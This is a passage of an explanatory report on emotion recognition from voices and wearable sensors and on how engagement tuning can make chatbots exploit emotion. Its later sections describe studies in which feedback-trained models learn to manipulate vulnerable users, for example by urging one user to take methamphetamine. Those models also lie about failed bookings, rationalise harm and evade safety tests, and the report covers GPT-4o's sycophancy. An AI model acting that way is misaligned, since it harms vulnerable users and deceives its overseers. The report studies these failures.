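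The balanced test also overstates how well a detector of rare emotions works, because fear made up 12.5% of the test clips but under 2% of the training clips that had one of the eight labels.

### Scores for arousal, valence and dominance

In the other task, teams predicted listeners' average ratings on three scales from 1 to 7. Besides valence and arousal, the listeners rated dominance, which runs from weak to strong. The organisers scored each scale with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

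CCC = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / [s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²]

Here r is the ordinary correlation between predictions and ratings, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. Ordinary correlation only measures whether predictions rise and fall with the ratings, while the CCC also penalises predictions that are too high, too low or too bunched together. If a system's predictions rise and fall exactly with the ratings but are spread half as widely, its ordinary correlation is 1 but its CCC is 0.8. If the spread is right but every prediction is one standard deviation too high, the CCC is 0.67.

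Lertpetchpun and colleagues won with scores of 0.683 for arousal, 0.642 for valence and 0.498 for dominance. After a year of competition, these were only slightly above the baseline's 0.639, 0.623 and 0.478. Tzeng and colleagues had the best valence score, 0.695, with a system that combined speech and text.

These figures are much better than chance, but a system that achieves them may still be unable to measure small differences in feeling. On another part of the corpus, Tzeng and colleagues calculated a valence CCC of 0.06 for clips rated from 1 to 3, 0.45 for those rated from 3 to 5 and 0.20 for those rated from 5 to 7. The CCC tends to fall when the ratings cover a narrower range, but 0.06 still suggests that the system could hardly distinguish a speaker who sounded somewhat unhappy from one who sounded miserable.

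### Why acted speech gives higher scores

Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, used 6,902 Italian recordings in which 431 speakers acted out one of seven emotions. Their best classifier had an average recall of 0.825 on speakers who were not in its training data. The podcast winner's average recall was 0.432, which is the same as its accuracy because its test set had an equal number of clips for each emotion.

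Acting probably explains much of the gap, though the language and the number of emotions also differ. An actor tries to make one emotion recognisable, and the label records that emotion. Podcast speakers may be mildly annoyed, amused and tired at once, without trying to show it. The Italian collection also had equal numbers of clips for each emotion, so the classifier had plenty of examples of fear to learn from.

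Training on acted speech can even make a system worse at judging emotion in natural speech. El-Tawil and colleagues trained WavLM on podcasts and compared its valence predictions with the self-ratings of people giving unscripted monologues. The CCC was 0.258, but it fell to 0.040 after further training on a collection of acted conversations. A supplier that tested its system on actors should therefore repeat the test on real calls.

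### When the listeners disagree

*Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 for the emotion labels in MSP-Podcast, as low as in the Mandarin clinic recordings. About 19% of clips had no agreed label. The challenge left these clips out of its test, which made the test easier than classifying real speech.

Disagreement among listeners limits the score even an ideal system could reach. Suppose 60% of all listeners would call a clip fearful and 40% would call it surprised. If the official label is the majority vote of five listeners picked at random, it will be "fear" 68% of the time. A system that knew the exact split and always answered "fear" would therefore match the label on only 68% of such clips.

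Giordano and colleagues saw this effect in the Italian recordings, where five listeners voted on the emotion in each one. A classifier trained on the most common vote was right about 92% of the time when all five agreed, 48% when the vote was tied, and 44% when the winning emotion had two votes.

This doesn't make 0.43 the ceiling for podcasts, because combining votes removes some of the noise. In the Italian study, single listeners matched the intended emotion 66% of the time, while the most common vote among five matched it 79%of the time. Kappa alone isn't enough to calculate the ceiling, which also depends on how the votes split on each clip.

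Some developers now train on the split of votes, so a clip with three votes for fear and two for surprise counts as 60% fear and 40% surprise. When Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues trained four of their models on single labels instead, macro-F1 fell by a relative 8% on average. A product could also show its results as a split. A bank that saw "fear 0.6, surprise 0.4", for example, would have a reason to ask the caller a question before acting.

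### Speech models and live assistants in 2026

General-purpose speech models can process a voice without a separate emotion classifier. In June 2026, *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou) tested whether a caller's tone affected the decisions of four live systems: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni models. In one scenario, the system played a bank officer checking a transfer of $8,400. A synthetic caller authorised it in either a calm voice or a frightened one that could suggest someone was forcing her.

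The four systems approved 19 of the 20 transfers requested by a bank customer who sounded frightened. In another scenario, all four ended an emergency callback with a crying caller who insisted that nothing was wrong. Yet three of them usually identified the fear or distress correctly when asked about it directly. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, called the calm bank customer frightened in all 20 runs.

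Bartelds and colleagues then added an instruction to notice how the caller sounded and not to act on the words alone if the voice signalled distress or coercion. The systems now escalated 15 of the 20 frightened transfers, and failed to approve 4 of the 20 calm ones. In the emergency scenario, they mentioned the crying more often but still ended 19 of 20 calls. The figures are rough, with five runs per system and one script per scenario, but they show that a few words in the deployer's prompt, which callers never see, can determine whether tone affects a decision. An auditor should ask for that prompt and repeat the calls with and without the instruction.

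Mild emotion is much harder to detect than crying. For *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) recorded 353 questions in a synthetic voice, with neutral or frustrated wording and a neutral or frustrated tone. They asked eight audio models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, to ignore the content and label the tone. When only the tone was frustrated, no model labelled more than 3.1% of clips as frustrated, but seven of the eight recognised strong acted anger in 73% to 100% of clips.

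People found the mild frustration difficult too. Ten listeners were right 65% of the time on short excerpts, where guessing would give 50%, but the models did no better than guessing on the same excerpts. In the two open models, linear probes could partly distinguish the tones in the audio-processing layers (67% and 69% accuracy), but less well at the point where the model answers (61% and 54%). Some information about tone therefore enters these models, but it mostly doesn't reach the reply.

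The frustrated tone had no detectable effect on the accuracy of seven of the eight models. The eighth, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, answered 7.7 percentage points more questions correctly with the frustrated tone, although it labelled only 1.7% of those clips as frustrated. One such result among eight models could be chance. If it is real, a model's answers can depend on a caller's tone even when the model labels that tone neutral.

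Further training may change this quickly. On the emotional-intelligence test in *EmoS* (2026), people averaged 84.8%, while two older commercial models, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 54%. Training with the EmoS method raised the small open model Qwen2.5-Omni from 36.5% to 80.6%, though the test comes from the same project and so favours the method.

### From English to Mandarin

Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, trained a WavLM model on about 100 hours of English podcasts and adapted it to Taiwanese Mandarin. With 10 hours of Mandarin, it predicted arousal about as well as a model trained on 100 hours of Mandarin alone (a concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC, of 0.548 against 0.554). It needed 20 hours to match that model on valence, for which both had a CCC of only about 0.27. Neither model's CCC for dominance exceeded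 0.11.

So arousal seems to carry over fairly well between these two languages. The model trained only on Mandarin did no better on valence, so a failure of transfer doesn't fully explain the low score. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect the cause is WavLM's original training, which was mostly in English. That would fit the evidence that much of speech models' performance on valence comes from words, since a model that recognises few Mandarin words would have less information to use. A bank that adapted its English system this way might detect that a Mandarin-speaking caller is agitated but not whether she is pleased or upset.

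### What speakers say they feel

El-Tawil and colleagues knew of only two audio collections in which speakers had rated their own valence and arousal. In one, people rated themselves straight after an unscripted monologue. A WavLM model trained on podcasts predicted arousal in these recordings with a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.48 against observers' ratings, but 0.03 against the speakers' own.

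Imitating the observers more closely wouldn't help, because their arousal ratings didn't agree with the speakers' either (a CCC of −0.04). A caller may sound calm while her heart is racing, or talk loudly out of habit.

The same kind of model did much better on the other collection, of acted conversations, scoring 0.53 for arousal and 0.42 for valence. But those speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they may partly have judged how they looked and sounded.

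The high valence scores for personally significant content came from a language model working from transcripts, so they are weak evidence about analysing a caller's voice. The researchers had also used the same model to classify passages as significant, and they checked a random tenth of its scores.

The bank's supplier can therefore reasonably claim to estimate roughly how activated a caller sounds and how pleasant her speech seems to listeners. That may justify speaking to her more slowly and clearly, but not entering "afraid" in her customer record or choosing an offer on that basis.

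## Inference from heart rate, skin and other bodily signals

Suppose the bank's customer is wearing a smartwatch when she discovers that £900 is missing. The watch picks up changes in her body that she cannot easily control and may not notice, as well as the effects of running upstairs to find her bank card.

### What a wearable measures

Most smartwatches measure the pulse by shining light into the skin and measuring how much comes back, which changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through the wrist. An electrocardiogram (ECG) instead records the heart's electrical activity, often through a chest strap.

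Software then calculates heart rate and heart-rate variability, or how much the gap between beats varies. Gaps of 800, 850 and 780 milliseconds give a heart rate of 74 beats a minute, as do gaps of 810, 811 and 809, but the second set has far less variability. Some watches also have a thermometer and a pair of electrodes that measure skin conductance, which rises as the skin gets sweatier.

The autonomic nervous system, which runs the body's automatic functions, affects all these signals. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action by speeding up the heart and triggering sweat, while its parasympathetic branch slows the heart. Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings*, tested 45 people with the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview followed by surprise mental arithmetic. On average, heart rate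 and skin conductance rose and heart-rate variability fell, though the signals varied a lot. Skin temperature changes more slowly. Shahriar (2025), in *Why Nonlinear Models Matter*, attributes its shifts both to blood vessels narrowing under stress and to the heat of exercise.

In theory, these signals should track arousal better than valence, because the body prepares for action in much the same way whether someone has just lost £900 or won it.

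### What else raises a pulse

Exercise and fear both speed up the heart and make people sweat. Puri (2026), in *Why Two Emotions Can Produce the Exact Same Biometric Signal*, describes waiting nervously to give a speech while an Oura ring showed the same heart-rate pattern as during a Pilates class.

Other everyday causes are harder to spot. Heat and humidity make skin damp. Caffeine stimulates the nervous system, so a strong coffee can change the pulse and raise skin conductance in someone whose mood hasn't changed. Water from hand-washing also raises conductance. If the strap is loose, the electrodes lose contact with the skin and the reading drops sharply. When contact returns, the reading rises just as suddenly, and software can misclassify the rise as a burst of sweat.

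Fitbit's Body Response algorithm, which detects signs of stress, filters out some of these effects. It uses movement to recognise exercise and a pressure sensor to help recognise water, and it discards minutes in which the electrodes were off the skin at least half the time. Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues, who all worked for Fitbit's owner, Google, describe no filter for caffeine. During a week of ordinary life, the pulse signal was too noisy to give heart-rate variability in 38.9% of minutes.

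Talking can look like stress in skin conductance measured at the wrist. *Unit-Independent Low-Rate Wrist GSR Processing for Stress Detection Using Phasic nSCR Features* (2026) reports balanced accuracies of 0.82 for telling the Trier stress test from sitting and 0.87 for telling it from standing, but neutral speech was harder to tell from the test. Balanced accuracy is average recall, so guessing scores 0.50 here. A system that compares a customer with her resting state while she talks to her bank on the phone may mistake speech for distress.

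### WESAD: stress in the laboratory

WESAD, a widely used collection of recordings, covers 15 people who wore sensors on the chest and wrist. According to *Time Series Classification via Topological Data Analysis* (2021), the participants spent about 20 minutes on quiet activities such as reading a magazine, 10 minutes on the Trier test and 7 minutes watching funny videos. The labels "neutral", "stress" and "amusement" are based on these activities, not on what people said they felt. A classifier that always answered "neutral" would be right about 54% of the time.

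Oliver and Dakshit (2025), in *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, trained the same small model separately on each signal from the chest sensor, then tested it on people who were not in the training data. The last row of the table is calculated from the length of each activity.

| Signal | Accuracy on new people | Average recall on new people |
|---|---|---|
| ECG | 83% | 66% |
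| Movement, three directions | 75–80% | 59–64% |
| Skin conductance | 75% | 58% |
| Breathing | 69% | 54% |
| Muscle activity | 61% | 44% |
| Skin temperature | 55% | 34% |
| Always "neutral" | about 54% | 33% |

Skin temperature was almost useless on its own, and muscle activity was only a little better. Movement did about as well as skin conductance, or better, probably because people hold themselves differently when giving a speech than when reading a magazine. A model can therefore score well on WESAD by recognising the activity.

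The ECG figures would fit a model that distinguished stress from rest but almost never recognised amusement. Given how long each activity lasted, such a model would have an accuracy of 81% and an average recall of 67%. A signal that follows arousal would be expected to miss amusement in this way, since someone quietly enjoying a video may show no more arousal than someone reading.

When the test people also appeared in the training data, average accuracy rose from 72% to 99.9%, and every signal, even skin temperature, exceeded 99.7%. Oliver and Dakshit warn that this increase doesn't measure the benefit of personalisation alone, because each person's training and test data came from the same session. A model trained on heartbeats also scored a macro-F1 of 0.92 on skin temperature without retraining, which supports their caution. The shape of a heartbeat seems unlikely to help a model classify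 temperature data, so the model may have learned something else that the recordings shared.

Some studies report near-perfect scores on new people too. In *From Stress to Affect*, Hagos, Aryal and Burge (2026) combined WESAD's wrist and chest signals and reached 99% accuracy, while two simpler methods reached 60% and 68%. They also report both 91% and 98% for what appears to be the same model using wrist signals alone. They warn that posture and other features of the experiment may have contributed to the 99% result. A supplier that cites 99% on WESAD should therefore show results from another setting.

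### SWELL: stress in office work

The SWELL experiment is closer to ordinary working life. Its 25 participants sorted email and edited documents for about 45 minutes under each of three conditions: no pressure, frequent interruptions and a time limit.

*Synheart Capacity* (Debele, Ademtew and Goytom, 2026) used heartbeats and skin conductance from the 21 people whose signals were good enough. On people outside the training data, its model detected stress with an average balanced accuracy of 0.70. Individual results ranged from 0.51, close to chance, to 0.98, so a customer could learn little from the average alone about how well the system would work for her.

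The labels are also questionable. The researchers, who work for Synheart AI, counted both interruptions and time pressure as stressful. But participants' own stress ratings rose by only 0.27 points under interruptions, compared with 0.94 under time pressure, and 15 of the 25 reported high effort and low stress when interrupted. The model may partly be detecting how hard people are working. Mistaking effort for stress would be a serious error in a tutoring program, since a pupil absorbed in a hard problem may not want an easier one.

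### The FEEL benchmark: 19 datasets

*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026) compared 16 model designs on 19 public datasets with skin conductance and optical pulse recordings. The datasets include data from laboratory film viewings, job interviews, hospital shifts and a 13-week study of university life. The researchers converted all the labels to high or low arousal and positive or negative valence.

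The best F1 score for arousal ranged from 0.45 on a set of speech and arithmetic tasks to 0.99 on simulated job interviews. For valence, it ranged from 0.40 on a public-speaking experiment to 0.98 on WESAD. These scores overstate typical performance because each comes from the design and combination of signals that did best on that dataset.

Arousal had less of an advantage over valence than the theory suggests. The best score for arousal was higher on nine datasets, the best score for valence was higher on nine, and one was tied. The averages were 0.72 for arousal and 0.69 for valence. One likely reason for the small gap is that many labels are based on the task participants were given. A stress test is both activating and unpleasant, so a model that detects only activation can also get the valence label right. Such a model couldn't distinguish a delighted customer from a terrified one,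 because both are activated.

Skin conductance alone gave the best or joint best result on 12 datasets for arousal and 13 for valence, so a watch with only a pulse sensor may lack the more useful signal.

The benchmark also tested models on datasets they had not been trained on. Models trained on task labels reached an F1 of up to 0.87 on experts' labels but only 0.63 on people's own reports. When models were trained on some real-life datasets and tested on another, none exceeded 0.49.

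The results also make some very high scores look doubtful. Hagos and colleagues reported 92% accuracy for arousal on EmoWear, a dataset of 48 people watching video clips. The best F1 score in FEEL for the same dataset was 0.67. The studies split the recordings differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a difference this large needs explaining.

### A week with a Fitbit

Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues tested Body Response on 87 Google employees for a week. The researchers prompted participants by phone five to seven times a day to rate how stressed they had felt at a given moment, from 1 to 5, and counted 3 or more as stress. They also surveyed participants about the cause of rises in their skin conductance, offering stress, heat or exertion, humidity and "unknown" as answers.

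People can't report exactly when stress began, so the researchers counted a detection as correct if it came within ten minutes of a reported stressful period, and then marked the whole period as correctly detected. This is reasonable, but it also makes detections more likely to count as correct by chance.

To measure that luck, they moved the detections to random times on the same day and repeated this 1,000 times. The random detections had a balanced accuracy of 0.63, and the real ones had 0.69. This difference of 0.06 was statistically significant, but much smaller than the 0.19 difference between 0.69 and the 0.50 usually expected from guessing.

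Body Response found 47% of the stressful minutes, and 47% of the minutes it flagged were stressful. The study's headline accuracy of 85% is less informative. Its other figures imply that about 15% of the minutes counted as stressful, so a watch that never reported stress would also have been right about 85% of the time. Body Response may be accurate enough for suggesting a few slow breaths, but not for deciding what to say to someone or what to sell them.

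### What fitting a model to one person adds

A smartwatch maker has an advantage over the bank because it can follow the same person for months, but laboratory results may overstate how much this helps. *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (Irfan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) used ECG recordings to distinguish positive from negative emotions. Accuracy was 69.9% on new people and 95.6% when the same people were in the training data. But each file contained one person's response to one emotion, and the second test used parts of the same file for both training and testing, so a model could often find the right label by recognising the recording.

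In *Take it Personally* (August 2026), Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski reported a harder test, using optical pulse data from Samsung watches that people wore in daily life. A phone app asked them whether they had felt an intense emotion at a particular moment. The 24 people in the test group gave 3,066 usable answers, of which 1,475 were "yes".

The researchers first trained a model on more than two million ten-second stretches of pulse data from 22 other people, without emotion labels. After further training, it could tell whether new people were moving or still, with a macro-F1 of up to 0.88, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. So the model could extract useful information from pulse data.

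The same approach failed for emotion. On new people, the models had a macro-F1 of 0.45 to 0.48, compared with 0.46 for random guessing. The timing of the questions may have made the task especially hard, because the app often asked them when an earlier model had detected signs of intense emotion. Some of the "no" answers therefore probably came from moments when the person's body was activated for another reason. A real product would also have to distinguish emotion from other causes of bodily activation.

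Kunc and colleagues then trained a separate model for each person on the first 30% of that person's days, used the next 20% to adjust it, and tested it on the rest. The best personal models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for guessing on the same days and 0.42 to 0.44 for models trained only on other people. Adding other people's data to the personal data lowered the score to between 0.44 and 0.47. The initial training on two million stretches of pulse data made no difference to the personal models.

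Personal data therefore helped, but the result was only 0.05 better than guessing. The gain was much smaller than in the laboratory studies, probably in part because the test used data from later days instead of other moments from the same session. The models used only pulse data, in ten-second stretches, so adding skin conductance or using longer stretches might improve them.

Personalisation can't fix a poor signal either. Kunc and colleagues excluded people with a body mass index of 30 or more because their optical signal was worse, and warn that the sensors can also work less well on darker skin. They advise people with heart disease or mental health disorders not to use systems trained on healthy people.

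### Who holds the data, and whether chatbots use it

Makers of watches and rings, such as Fitbit, Samsung, WHOOP, Oura and Garmin, collect bodily signals, and some of this data now reaches chatbots. *Samsung aims to help you make more sense of health data* (Holt, 2026) reported in July that Samsung was offering eligible US users a beta version of its Health Assistant chatbot.

According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, US users can connect ChatGPT to Apple Health or Android's Health Connect, which can pass on data from WHOOP, Oura and Garmin devices. The connected data can include heart rate, according to OpenAI's health privacy notice. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, reported the Android launch in November.

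With the user's permission, ChatGPT can use this data in any conversation where it is relevant. OpenAI's examples include explaining laboratory results, following sleep trends and finding a restaurant that suits an allergy. The company doesn't mention inferring emotions or changing ChatGPT's tone in response to them. It says it does not use the synced data to target ads or train its foundation models.

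As of early December 2026, no conversational product on the market appears to be documented as inferring a user's emotion from bodily signals and adapting its replies. Researchers at the University of Ottawa have built a prototype that comes close. It combines heart rate, tone of voice and text to offer support before the user asks for it (Popa, 2026, *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds*).

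People can also make such inferences without a purpose-built product. In *Which coworker stresses you out most?*, Sood (2026) reports that Pankaj Tanwar, a WHOOP user, combined his heart-rate data with his work calendar and used Claude to rank colleagues by how much they seemed to stress him. His heart may have sped up because he was presenting or had just had coffee, so the ranking is unfair to his colleagues.

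A chatbot with access to heart data could infer users' emotions from it even without a documented emotion feature. An auditor can check for this with the same kind of contrast test used for voices, using test accounts with calm and agitated heart-rate records instead of calm and fearful recordings.

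## How training and tuning turn adaptation towards engagement or persuasion

Emotion detectors make many mistakes, but these do little to protect users when a company tunes its product for engagement, meaning measured use such as session length, messages sent or return visits. Even if a detector is wrong about most of the people it flags, acting on its flags can raise average engagement, and tuning then favours doing so. Nobody has to plan this, because the product's behaviour can change gradually as developers keep optimising one measure, a process known as drift.

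### An invented chatbot with lonely users

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot can let a conversation end or prolong it, for instance by answering a goodbye with another personal question, as some companion apps do. One user in five is lonely. Prolonging the chat with a lonely user adds 8 minutes of use. Other users find the question annoying and cut later chats short, so prolonging the chat with one of them loses 3 minutes. The company tunes the chatbot to maximise average minutes per user.

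If the chatbot can't tell who is lonely, it has to treat everyone alike. Prolonging every chat changes the average by:

0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.8 minutes

Tuning therefore steers the chatbot away from prolonging, and lonely users get the same goodbye as everybody else.

Now the company adds a detector with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Among 1,000 users, it flags 140 of the 200 lonely ones and 160 of the 800 others. Prolonging only the flagged chats gains 140 × 8 = 1,120 minutes and loses 160 × 3 = 480. The net gain is 640 minutes, or 0.64 per user, so tuning now favours prolonging those chats. It does so even though 53% of the flagged users (160 of 300) aren't lonely.

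| Policy | Lonely users | Other users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never prolong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always prolong | +8 | −3 | −0.8 |
| Prolong when flagged | +5.6 | −0.6 | +0.64 |
| Prolong with a perfect detector | +8 | 0 | +1.6 |

The detector could be much worse and still change the policy. If p is the share of flagged users who are lonely, prolonging produces a net gain when 8p > 3(1 − p), or when p is above 3/11 (about 27%). That is only a little more than the 20% in the whole population. A detector with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity would put p exactly at that threshold, compared with 50% on both measures for a coin toss.

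If other users disliked the extra question strongly enough, tuning would reject it, which would protect lonely users. For example, if the question reduced the time other users spent by 10 minutes instead of 3, using the first detector would reduce average time by 0.48 minutes per user.

The example doesn't show that prolonging conversations is bad for lonely users. Eight more minutes might comfort someone or keep her from calling a friend, and both count as success under the company's measure. The average rise of 0.64 minutes also hides the much larger rise of 5.6 minutes among lonely users. Similarly, MIT Media Lab says of its research with OpenAI that emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group, so its effects may not be noticeable in platform-wide averages.

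### Four routes to the same behaviour

The invented chatbot could end up prolonging lonely users' chats in four ways:

1. The deployer instructs it. Someone writes "keep lonely users talking" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. An auditor who gets hold of the prompt can read it there.
2. Product experiments select for it. In an A/B test, the company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the one with better figures. The people who choose the winner may never learn why it won.
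3. Training on user feedback rewards it. Users rate replies, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. If lonely users like the extra question, the model can learn to ask it whenever a message sounds lonely.
4. A live system learns it from engagement. The product keeps updating itself from what users do, so its behaviour may change between one audit and the next.

A written instruction is the most deliberate of these. Simons (2026), in *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI*, reported that leaked documents about Scout, Microsoft's assistant for carrying out tasks at work, included the aim to "make people addicted" to it. Microsoft replied that it wanted to give people time back and was not encouraging dependency. The report doesn't show that anyone turned the aim into instructions for Scout.

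Companies have long used experiments to select chatbots that hold people's attention. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used signals from conversations on the Chai Research platform for social chatbots to train a model that scored possible replies. The chatbot then discarded replies with low scores. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70%. They proposed continually retraining both the chatbot and the scoring model on the latest conversations.

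The evidence on live learning comes mainly from systems that recommend content. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that its developers could train on its own users' reactions once they had fully deployed it. In online tests, this raised time spent in the app by 0.30% and watch time by 0.61%, or by 0.27% and 0.54% when a model's predictions of users' reactions supplied the reward. These results show that companies can train a system this way at scale, but they aren't evidence that a chatbot has learned to exploit emotion through such training, because OneRec-V2 chooses videos and doesn't hold conversations.

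### Training on thumbs-up from simulated users

The clearest demonstration of feedback training going wrong is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, and repeated the cycle with the new version.

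They built four kinds of environment, with about 128,000 different opening situations between them.

| Environment | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the user and leave out the dangers |
| Booking assistance | No mention of a failed booking | To say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
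| Action advice | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it | To nudge undecided users towards it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would prefer an honest answer, so they split the users into a "gameable" group that rewarded validation and a group that rewarded appropriate advice. Another model wrote a background for each user, in which gameable users came across as gullible or overdependent on their chatbot therapist and the others as independent.

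The chatbot in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) could read users' backgrounds, and training taught it to use them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, it learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while treating nearly everyone else properly. For example, the trained model tells Pedro, who is addicted to methamphetamine and afraid of losing his job, to take the drug to get through the week.

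This follows the same logic as the invented chatbot. Encouraging everyone would have lost too many ratings from the other 98%, but a cue that separated the groups made it worthwhile to encourage a few users. The effect persisted when the backgrounds no longer mentioned gullibility, so the cue doesn't have to mention it. But the cue in this experiment was a lasting trait described in words. A record of a user's moods might work too, though the experiment didn't test that, and a mood inferred from a voice would be much noisier.

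### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when they made up to 75% of the data safety examples. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

Then they used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried prompting it with a plain question about harm, a list of written principles, and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most blatant cases, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that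 got through.

In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned another kind of deception, discouraging people from booking at all. It told one user who wanted film festival tickets that reading so many subtitles could be tiring. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because removing one behaviour leaves the reward for a subtler one in place.

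Existing tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users rather than be accurate) often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of the therapy-talk users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. A test is unlikely to trigger the behaviour if it never presents the cue.

The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, which is another reason not to rely on a chatbot's own account of its behaviour.

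These results show what training can produce when a few users reward harm, but not how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the action-advice simulation was especially artificial, because it was designed to give users who did something harmful a good experience.

### What real feedback has shown since 2024

Meta tried training on feedback from real users, with less alarming results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About one reply in 1,000 receives one. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

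The tests compared two versions rewarded for hearts with an otherwise identical chatbot that had no such reward. Each version answered at least a million user prompts. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness scores by 4%. A larger weight raised the rate by 28% and lowered helpfulness scores by 16%. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

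But the chatbot became more likely to end conversations. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, so the reward favoured farewells. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the more heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye several times in a row. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Feedback training exaggerates whatever behaviour is associated with the signal, so it doesn't always produce a chatbot that tries to keep users talking. A company that rewarded time spent chatting might have got the opposite result. Han and colleagues didn't report whether the change affected vulnerable users differently.

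Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful incentives in more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. They used an automated classifier to identify conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

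Users gave ratings well below average when they had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret, for example after sending a message Claude had drafted and then feeling it wasn't really theirs. Ratings stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Developers can learn from a thumbs-down about harm that users notice, but users who believe something false have no reason to complain. The comparison can't show how the same people would have rated a better reply.

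Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people would prefer and supplies a reward during training. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, they generated up to 32 replies and selected those with the highest scores. The selection had little effect on harmful deference in either direction. So a broader training signal can avoid the strong push towards deference that raw ratings might give, but it won't necessarily correct a model that already defers too readily.

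Optimising for persuasion can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. On simulated social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Deception increased even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, which suggests that prompt instructions may not be enough when the training reward encourages the opposite behaviour.

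### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, feedback training and product experiments together changed ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that the company finished releasing on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

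The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable replies. ChatGPT's memory of its users also seemed to increase sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

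OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report testing how much each change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a similar explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reporting that the teams investigating the update concluded that its training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

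Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed current and former employees, report that OpenAI had compared several candidate versions and that people who used the winner, known internally as HH, were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going. Training had probably made HH more agreeable, and its appeal to users in the experiment then counted in favor of releasing it.

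OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o the next day. The public evidence doesn't show that GPT-4o targeted people it judged to be vulnerable. But a model that validates whatever feelings users express can still do the most harm to people who are angry or frightened, even if it doesn't single them out.

### Training for warmth, and false beliefs

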